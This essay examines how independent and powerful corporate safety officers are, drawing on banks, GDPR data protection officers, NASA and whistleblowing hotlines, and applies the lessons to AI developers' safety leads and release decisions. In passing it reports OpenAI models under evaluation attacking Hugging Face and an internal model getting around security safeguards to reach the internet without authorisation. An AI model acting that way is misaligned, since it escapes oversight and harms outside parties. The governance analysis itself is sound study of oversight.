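- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
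- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's committee

They combined these six measures into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method. Banks that score high on one measure tend to score high on others, and the method sets the weights to best capture this shared pattern. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide how much rank should count compared with committee meetings.

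Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. For a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a bank from the average), the fall was 5.4% smaller the following year, which would take the average from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the fall was 13.2% smaller, which would take the average to about 4.1%.

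Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% smaller losses on the worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis effects, because those figures come from comparing banks with one another. They also found at first that banks with a high index held fewer risky mortgage securities, but this result disappeared when they controlled more fully for bank size.

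The pay figures are less reliable than they appear. American companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of the observations. Otherwise, the researchers assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth person on the list. For banks with no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay or a similar estimate. They argue that these assumptions should make a link with risk harder to find. But a board can't use the index to estimate how much difference a pay rise would make. The index also leaves out who could fire the officer, which was Hoffman and colleagues' main concern.

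The selection effect is a problem here too, since a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks with the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable. The link remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a stable attitude. But a bank that had recently become more cautious could still have both promoted its risk officer and cut its risks. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes don't explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli say the two explanations are very hard to separate.

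Even so, this is more encouraging than the finding that banks forced to appoint a chief risk officer under the Dodd-Frank Act became no safer. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so after that the index varied only with the officer's seniority and the board's committee. Appointing a senior officer may therefore reduce risk even if just creating the position does not.

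A study of mortgage lenders found something similar. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, examined American subprime mortgages that lenders sold to investors. A lender that sells a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay, because the investors will bear any loss. Keys and colleagues found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem.

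Ellul and Yerramilli describe measuring a risk manager's power by that person's share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives. Lenders with a higher share had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made. Elsewhere Ellul and Yerramilli describe this as a measure of the chief financial officer's power, so it may not isolate the person in charge of risk.

Both studies treat pay as a sign of power. A lender that pays its risk manager well probably listens to them, and may also attract better candidates. But paying a powerless officer more wouldn't necessarily make them effective, and a bonus tied to profits could even make them less willing to object.

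### Volkswagen's integrity director

After its emissions scandal broke in September 2015, Volkswagen recruited Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court who had been director for integrity and legal affairs at the carmaker Daimler. She took the equivalent job at Volkswagen in January 2016, with a seat on the management board, about as high a rank as a company can give an integrity director. In a German company of this kind, a separate supervisory board appoints management board members and can remove them early only for good cause. Hohmann-Dennhardt therefore had much of the protection that Hoffman and colleagues recommend.

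She left after 13 months. Volkswagen said they parted by mutual agreement after disagreeing about her responsibilities and the future structure of her department. Weeks earlier, the company had agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, so it lost its integrity director just as it had to carry out its promised reforms.

Outsiders can't tell whether Hohmann-Dennhardt asked for powers that a good integrity director needs or whether the other executives had reasonable objections. Her successor, Hiltrud Werner, who had run Volkswagen's internal audit, stayed for five years, so it was possible to last in the post. But the case shows how a company can part with a well-protected officer without dismissing them. Press reports put Hohmann-Dennhardt's severance at more than €10 million, which Volkswagen could easily afford. A payment like this lets an officer afford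 to leave when they disagree with their colleagues, but it doesn't help whoever has to continue the argument inside the company.

### Legal protection for data protection officers

Data protection officers in the European Union have legal protection that few other officers have. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer may not tell the officer how to do their job, and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management. They may have other duties, but the employer must make sure these don't create a conflict of interest.

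An employer can get around the rule on dismissal by claiming that it is removing a troublesome officer as part of a restructuring. German law closes much of this gap. If an employer in Germany is legally required to have a data protection officer, it can dismiss one on its staff only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice.

The EU's Court of Justice considered this law in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, made the head of its legal team its data protection officer in February 2018 and dismissed that person in July, saying it was outsourcing both kinds of work. German courts held that this wasn't just cause, and the Federal Labour Court asked whether EU law permitted such strict protection. The Court of Justice ruled that a country may protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as employers can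 still remove someone who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned whether a data protection officer's other role created a conflict of interest. The officer, who worked at the semiconductor company X-FAB, also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed the officer from the data protection role after the state's data protection authority asked it to. The Court of Justice said a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then have to check their own decisions. It left national courts to apply this test case by case. The Federal Labour Court then decided that chairing the works council was typically incompatible with the data protection role and upheld the removal.

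The Belgian regulator had already taken a strict view in 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed its compliance, risk management and audit departments. The regulator found a conflict of interest even though these departments also look for problems. It reasoned that the head of a department decides how it uses personal data, and so can't independently supervise that use. The fine was tiny for a company of this size, but other companies could learn from the ruling which combinations to avoid.

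These rules don't guarantee independence in practice. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported on a survey by 25 authorities with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do the job. The board also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicts of interest or didn't report to top management, years after the GDPR had prohibited or restricted each of these. Officers and their employers answered the questions themselves, so the survey may well have understated the problems. It also didn't test whether independent officers prevent more breaches.

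The EU protects the data protection officers of its own institutions more strongly. They serve terms of three to five years, and an institution can dismiss one early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EU's data protection supervisor consents. An employer therefore can't remove a critic by reorganising a department. But such a rule needs an outside regulator that knows the job well enough to judge whether the officer is doing it badly or just making the employer uncomfortable.

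### The Responsible Scaling Officer's other job

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still appears to be its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). An undated NeuronFeed profile, *Jared Kaplan*, lists him in the role, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a successor. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, also held another senior post. AI Productivity reported that he remained chief technology officer after handing over the RSO role.

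As chief science officer, Kaplan presumably helps decide what research the company does and how it develops its models, and as RSO he approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying those models. The GDPR's rule on conflicts doesn't apply to the RSO, but a data protection officer with comparable control over the use of personal data would very probably have a conflict under it. Kaplan also helps write the rules he has to apply, although the board must approve them.

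The governance section of Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't state who appoints the RSO, who can remove them, who sets their pay or whether they may hold another post. The company commits to keeping the position, but if an RSO refused to approve a plan, the policy wouldn't prevent the company from replacing them with someone more willing. Requiring the board to approve any change of RSO would at least make the directors ask the reason for the change.

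Anthropic's policy lets employees report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and at least one board member must receive any report about the RSO's own conduct. That board member need not be independent of management. In 2024 the contact on the board was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic named her as chair of the board in its October 2026 filing. An employee might hesitate to complain to one co-founder about another.

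### Shares in the company

Equity gives an RSO a further reason to approve a release. Consider an invented co-founder who owns 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. If the co-founder delays a model and the share price falls by 10%, the loss is easy to work out:

personal loss = stake × company value × fall in price = 1% × $1 trillion × 10% = $1 billion

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the hypothetical co-founder had already given that share away, the loss would be $200 million, still far more than most officers would lose by being fired. The pledge probably matters more than the dollar amounts alone, since someone who already has a few billion dollars may not care much about another $200 million. But a founder who plans to give shares to charity may still want them to be worth a lot.

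Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, which makes the financial cost of delaying a model easier to see. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money or arranges a share sale, whereas a listed company's share price can fall within minutes of an announcement. A safety lead who delays a model could make most of their colleagues poorer that same day, which would be uncomfortable even if the lead owned no shares.

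The business plan worsens the conflict. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of the company's strategy, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Automated AI research is also one of the dangers that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess. The RSO therefore has to judge the safety of a capability on which the company's growth and share value may depend.

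Owning shares can also encourage care. Keys and colleagues found that lenders made somewhat better subprime loans when mortgage brokers had to risk their own money. A founder whose fortune is in one company similarly has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it. But much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people with no connection to the company, whereas a bad loan costs the people who made it. Shares also give an officer little reason to worry about harm that nobody would trace to the model.

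Anthropic restricts the financial interests of its trustees and of the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The rule for reviewers also covers their superiors, and individual reviewers can't have a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works at the company. The RSO has more influence over a release than any of them, but the policy sets no similar conditions for that role.

### What a founder can do that an outsider can't

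There is a good case for giving the role to a founder anyway. A chief executive can dismiss a newly hired safety lead and describe the departure as a difference of style. Doing this to Kaplan would be much harder, because he has worked with the other founders for years and his resignation would alarm employees and investors. He is also one of the seven initial members of the founders' holding company, so he could lose the title of RSO and still have a say in how the holding company votes.

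A founder also has technical authority. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, so researchers would find it hard to dismiss his doubts about a model as a misunderstanding. An outside lawyer in the same post might need weeks to learn which questions to ask, and the model could be in use by then.

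The bank studies mildly support this argument because they link senior risk officers with lower risk. But they measure whether an officer had power, and provide little evidence on whether the officer wanted to use it against colleagues. Chief risk officers are also seldom founders or large shareholders of their banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with long-serving chief executives tended to have weaker risk functions, which suggests that founders may not tolerate strong opposition from one another.

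A founder is probably the better choice when the main danger is that executives will ignore or remove the safety lead. If the danger is instead that everyone at the top, including the safety lead, has the same reasons to go ahead with a release, an outsider without shares is better. Shared incentives seem at least as serious a danger at a newly listed company competing closely with rivals. Kaplan may well be willing to stop a profitable release, but outsiders have little way to verify this.

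### Who can remove other safety leads

Safety leads at other AI developers mostly lack a founder's job security. American employers can generally dismiss staff at any time for any legal reason, and no leading developer seems to have published a rule requiring board approval to remove its safety lead. An interim lead, as Saachi Jain first was at OpenAI, is in a particularly weak position to oppose a release, since the executives who want to release the model may also decide whether the appointment becomes permanent. OpenAI hasn't said that its Safety and Security Committee has any say over who leads safety.

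Shane Legg co-founded Google DeepMind, so he probably has some of the standing there that Kaplan has at Anthropic. Natasha Crampton was a long-serving lawyer at Microsoft rather than a founder.

As an adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks took a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares, an unusual arrangement that left him almost no financial reason to approve of what the company did. But the company could ignore his advice without consequence, and he had no staff there to find out what it was doing.

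California's SB 53 gives safety leads some protection. It bars large developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, including to their own superiors. A lead who loses their job after such a report can sue. The act doesn't protect a lead who objects to a release for a lesser reason, such as tests too rushed to be informative, unless the rush also broke the act. It also doesn't require just cause for every dismissal, whereas German law does for data protection officers. A developer can therefore still eliminate the lead's job when it merges its safety team into another department, as long as it isn't punishing a protected report.

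## Authority to delay or stop a release

Colleagues can still ignore a safety lead whose job is secure. The effect of the lead's objection depends on the authority that comes with the post.

Suppose the safety lead at an AI developer thinks that users could easily get around a new model's safeguards. If the lead can only advise, the head of product can still release the model as planned. If the lead can demand a written answer, the head of product must first explain, under their own name, why the company should go ahead. A lead with sign-off authority can delay the release until the safeguards improve. A lead who can halt work already under way can stop a training run or withdraw a model that customers are using.

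| Power | What the safety lead can do | If the lead does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a delay | The release goes ahead |
| Demand a written answer | Make an executive explain a refusal | The release goes ahead |
| Withhold approval | Keep the release waiting | The release waits |
| Halt work under way | Stop training or withdraw a model | The work continues |

The last column matters because safety leads are often unsure. Only sign-off authority makes the company wait while the lead decides. Halting a training run interrupts expensive work by many colleagues, so a lead will probably want strong evidence first. But sign-off authority also has limits. A lead who has to approve every small update may stop reading them carefully, and one who approves only major releases depends on somebody else to decide which releases are major.

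The power to demand a written answer can be surprisingly effective. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply formally within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A company executive required to reply in writing might hesitate to sign a letter that a court could later read. But the company's lawyers might, for the same reason, try to keep the disagreement out of writing.

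At an AI developer, release approval can also come too late, because a model can do damage before its release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A safety lead who controls only the release date has no say over what happens before then.

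### When the general counsel approves share trades

The best evidence for sign-off authority comes from the rules on when executives may trade their own company's shares. Executives often know about good or bad results before investors do. An executive who sells $1 million of shares just before bad news cuts the price by 10% avoids a $100,000 loss, which falls on the buyers instead. Trading on important information before it is public is illegal, and many companies also restrict insiders' trades in the weeks before they announce results.

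In *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (2011), Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor compared companies' trading policies with insiders' actual trades. Insiders made a substantial proportion of their trades during periods when company policy restricted trading, and these trades were generally more profitable than others. But where a company required its general counsel to approve a trade, insiders made much lower profits. Their trades also predicted the company's future performance less well, which suggests they relied less on inside knowledge.

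A company that requires approval may be stricter in other ways, so the selection effect could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is more specific than most evidence on ethics programmes, because it concerns one power held by one officer and the researchers measured the behaviour that power is supposed to prevent. They didn't have to rely on the company to detect and report misconduct, since American insiders must disclose their trades whether or not they have done anything wrong.

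Requiring approval probably works well here because the decision is narrow. The executive has to ask before a specific trade on a specific day, and the general counsel usually knows whether important news is coming. A refusal does the company almost no harm, since the executive can sell a few weeks later. If the executive trades without asking, the breach is easy to prove. An officer with a general duty to oversee ethical conduct has none of these advantages and may not hear about a decision until colleagues have made it.

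General counsels usually report to the chief executive, whose own trades they may have to refuse. If requiring their approval still reduces trading profits, a clear power over a small decision may partly make up for a lack of independence. It is less clear that this would hold for a model release, because a delay can cost a developer a great deal of revenue and the safety lead has to judge what a new model might do, while a general counsel can look up the date of an earnings announcement. The closest equivalent would be a narrow rule that nobody may release a model until the safety lead confirms that specific tests are complete.

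### Safety staff at NASA

NASA's safety staff had a much harder decision to influence, and for a long time they had little power over it. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted military images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

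The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report blamed the accident on NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the strike, but the board found them "present but passive". Much of their funding came from the shuttle programme, whose decisions they had to judge. The programme's managers also tended to have more data and more engineers, so a safety officer who objected would often lose the argument.

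The investigators also noticed that engineers who were worried about the wing had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers would normally have had to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't do that without the pictures. In a case like this, an adviser who can't prove the danger is overruled, but an officer whose approval is required can withhold it until somebody takes the pictures.

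The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Like the power to approve share trades, this power applied to a defined act, since a manager would need the authority's approval to fly with a part that didn't meet the standard.

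NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in 2005. It later reorganised it into separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, which can take disagreements with a programme manager up to the head of the agency.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam damage would mainly endanger the shuttle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two officers put their objections on record but did not appeal, and the shuttle flew safely in July. The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected, who had decided and why.

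The shuttle's later record can't show how much the reform achieved. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, after two losses in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of such a run would have been:

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%

NASA would therefore probably have lost no more shuttles even if the reform had done nothing. It also made technical changes to the shuttle, including to the foam.

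### The release decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and adds that there may be others:

- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
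- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

The second duty is a form of sign-off authority. The list doesn't expressly include a power to halt a training run, although the RSO could perhaps do so by refusing to approve its next stage. It also doesn't define which decisions are "relevant", but the RSO interprets the policy and so can presumably decide.

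According to Sharma's account of Anthropic's share offering documents, the company's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use.

The chief executive and the RSO receive each Risk Report along with criticism of it from colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders. They "make the ultimate determination" on the report and any plans that depend on it. If the report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must also approve it.

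Anthropic's policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. It seems to require both to approve, which would give each of them a veto. But the RSO is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't prohibit the chief executive from overruling them. The RSO might argue that their duty to interpret the policy gives them the final say, though making that argument to their own boss would be awkward. Anthropic could clarify who decides by adding a sentence to the policy.

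Elsewhere, the policy does let the RSO act alone. One of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review is that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out important information. This condition is met if the RSO, the chief executive, the board "or" the LTBT thinks so, which means any one of them is enough. For the release itself, Anthropic wrote "and" without explaining whether one objector can stop it.

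Between Risk Reports, the RSO's authority rests on the general duty to approve relevant decisions, because the policy's procedure for approval by the chief executive and the RSO refers only to Risk Reports. During that time, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an unreleased model that employees are using, it must publish one within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

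The RSO also now has fewer firm rules to enforce. Under the earlier policy, an RSO could point to a commitment to pause if protections weren't ready. For models that could greatly speed up research, Anthropic now commits to delay as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. In other cases it promises to "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI's analysis suggests that Anthropic could instead require the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability, which would take little effort and would let an RSO who objected make the case to the board.

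### The release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI is clearer about who makes the final decision. The April 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, lets the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

Staff first run automated tests of a model's capabilities, then do more detailed work with experts if the results warrant it. The advisory group reviews the findings and considers whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical level.

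The advisory group then reviews the safeguards. It may recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The head of safety can influence the recommendation but has no personal veto in this process.

The Critical threshold comes closest to a rule for halting work, because it requires safeguards while OpenAI is still developing the model. OpenAI first applied it in 2026, to its model Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

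Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies therefore have an incentive to judge that borderline results fall below the threshold, and GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for abandoning its old thresholds. OpenAI still declared that the Critical level had been reached, which is some evidence that the framework affected its behaviour. But it did so soon after its models had attacked another company, when a lenient reading would have been hard to defend.

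OpenAI may be moving towards requiring written answers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This would put the burden of proof where the Columbia investigators wanted it. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Requiring them would give a safety lead much more influence if the lead could also reject poor ones.

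### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also uses safety cases. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, an internal governance body has to judge the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. This gives a group sign-off authority. A group is harder to pressure than one person, but each member can more easily go along with the others.

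Microsoft promised in its 2025 framework to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Neither company's framework gives a safety lead a veto, so the lead has to persuade the council or the executives that the evidence justifies a pause.

### Releases that Anthropic held back

In February 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior safety staff told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that members of the Frontier Red Team tested it with outside biosecurity experts. The team offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and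 Anthropic released it slightly late.

The release would not have been delayed without the safety staff's warning. But they were advising a chief executive who was willing to listen, and Amodei wanted a longer delay than they had asked for. Bloomberg's account of the decision describes no role for Jared Kaplan, who was the RSO by then. That account also comes partly from Amodei, and a delay of a few days is a fairly mild test, even though the company was raising money at the time.

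In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, which was a more costly choice. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many as they could before attackers had similar tools. The company's policy doesn't seem to have required this. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and GovAI notes that the policy's third version dropped its references to cyber operations. The restriction is therefore evidence that Anthropic will hold back a valuable product. It only weakly suggests that the RSO's formal authority was the reason, and the Frontier Red Team's tests probably mattered more.

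On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and had put off training its next model. Reports differ on what was delayed for six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) report that training was delayed. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

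Earlier in 2026, GovAI's analysts wrote that they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, even under its old commitment. Anthropic has since delayed both training and releases without such a commitment. In the essay announcing the delays, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Johnson, Nolan and Lotz attribute the announcement to Amodei, and none of them mentions the RSO. Kaplan may have proposed the delays, insisted on them or simply agreed. The delays also have other plausible causes. Days earlier, Mills had reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits first. More than 100 protesters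 had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and did not follow a security incident.

Anthropic's use of the delay also depended on the chief executive. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Without them, the delay might have achieved little. The RSO is supposed to make sure that the policy has enough resources, but any safety lead would struggle to reassign that many engineers without the chief executive's support.

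Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That should somewhat reassure a safety lead who fears making colleagues poorer, but one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors like delays. Investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, according to Lotz, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A delay prompted by an incident is easier to justify to colleagues than one based on a forecast. As with the August slowdown, outsiders don't know whether the head of safety asked for this delay.

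### Hurried and skipped checks

Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person involved said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

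The safety staff finished the tests, and the results allowed the release under the company's framework, so nobody seems to have overruled a formal objection. But the staff had no control over the schedule. Staff who can only advise may find it hard to ask for another week after the invitations have gone out, and a rushed test is less likely to produce the evidence they would need to justify a delay. Amodei's reply to the team in Santa Cruz shows how much the chief executive's attitude matters when safety staff lack that control.

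Microsoft's late 2022 test of a new version of Bing on some users in India is a clearer case of a skipped approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. It later confirmed that some of the results came from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

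This board formally had more power than OpenAI's advisory group has now, since a release was meant to wait for its decision. But Microsoft had the model and could start the test without asking. Kokotajlo said that the board found out after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft said that the board approved the tests afterwards. Either way, once people in India were using the model, the board would have had to halt a test that its more powerful partner was already running, rather than just withhold approval.

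## How problems reach the officer

An officer can't use their authority if they don't know there is a decision to make, which seems to have been the joint safety board's problem with the Bing test in India.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that colleagues tested a new model without letting it reason step by step, so it looked less capable than it is. The engineer might tell the safety lead or send an anonymous report through a hotline. If the engineer does neither, an auditor might catch the mistake while checking a sample of tests. The lead might also spot it in a document that the testing team has to submit before release.

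Telling the lead is quickest, and the lead can ask questions, but the engineer has to be willing to annoy the people who ran the tests. A hotline makes reporting less daunting, though colleagues may guess who complained if only three people saw the test. An audit doesn't require anyone to speak up, but it may happen only once a year and cover only what is on the auditor's checklist. A required document arrives every time, but the testing team writes it and won't mention a weakness it hasn't noticed in its own test.

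Reports from people seem to catch many problems. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2016 that tips exposed nearly 40% of the fraud cases it studied. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of fraud, since a scheme that many colleagues can see is easier to report. Even 17 months is a long time at an AI developer, which may release several models in that period.

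### Testing hotlines by using them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American listed companies to offer an anonymous channel for accounting concerns, but regulators rarely checked whether these channels worked. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested them by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). A fifth of the companies had at least one fault that hindered reporting, and about a tenth didn't respond in time.

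*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), an earlier draft, gives more detail. Soltes drew the companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized ones. His inquiries concerned bribery, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination, and he phrased them as requests for advice so that the companies would have to answer them instead of filing them. He gave each company two weeks to reply.

Some phone lines were dead, some emails bounced, and some web links led to an error message or the company's home page. At one company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company's anonymous channel accepted emails only from staff accounts that identified the sender. These two faults seem worse than a dead line, because an employee might not notice until the company knew who they were. Soltes couldn't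 test 19 companies, mostly because they kept their hotline details behind a login, so the true share with faults may be higher than a fifth.

He also found that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, and that companies with more recent violations were more likely to do so. A company can have an innocent reason for discouraging anonymous reports, since they are harder to investigate.

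More encouragingly, about nine in ten companies replied in time, which is evidence against the view that most hotlines are only for show. However, a prompt reply doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, who said its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Wells Fargo's hotline also received many reports of fake accounts, but the bank's officers didn't follow up on them.

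The outcome of a report can also depend on who reads it. In the bribery inquiry, a city councillor with possible influence over the company's future zoning asked to use its car park for his child's school. Of the 46 companies that answered without asking for more information, about half said yes and the rest said no.

Soltes sent no follow-up messages and couldn't see what companies did internally, so his study mostly shows whether a report gets through and gets an answer. That is still worth knowing, and a safety lead could run the same test on their own hotline in an afternoon.

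### Why more reports can be a good sign

A board with a working hotline will want to know whether many reports are good or bad news. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. They analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest provider of these systems.

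*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same two researchers, summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. A company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

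Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports depends a lot on whether employees know about the channel and trust it, and doesn't mainly reflect how much is going wrong. Managers who hear about a problem early can also fix it before anyone sues. The earlier version found no sign that more internal reports led to more reports to regulators, which some executives might have feared.

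Good management could still explain part of the result. Companies that used their systems most were also more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. A chief executive who encourages staff to speak up may avoid lawsuits for other reasons too.

A low number of reports is therefore hard to interpret. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch recall compliance officers telling them that their executives' goal was zero reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees the hotline exists. A safety lead who has heard nothing for a year should probably ask a few engineers whether they know how to report a problem before concluding that there are no problems.

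The total also mixes very different complaints. In the published study, 54.9% of reports concerned human resources issues such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject Congress had required the channel for. An AI developer's hotline could likewise receive many complaints about managers and no reports of skipped safety tests.

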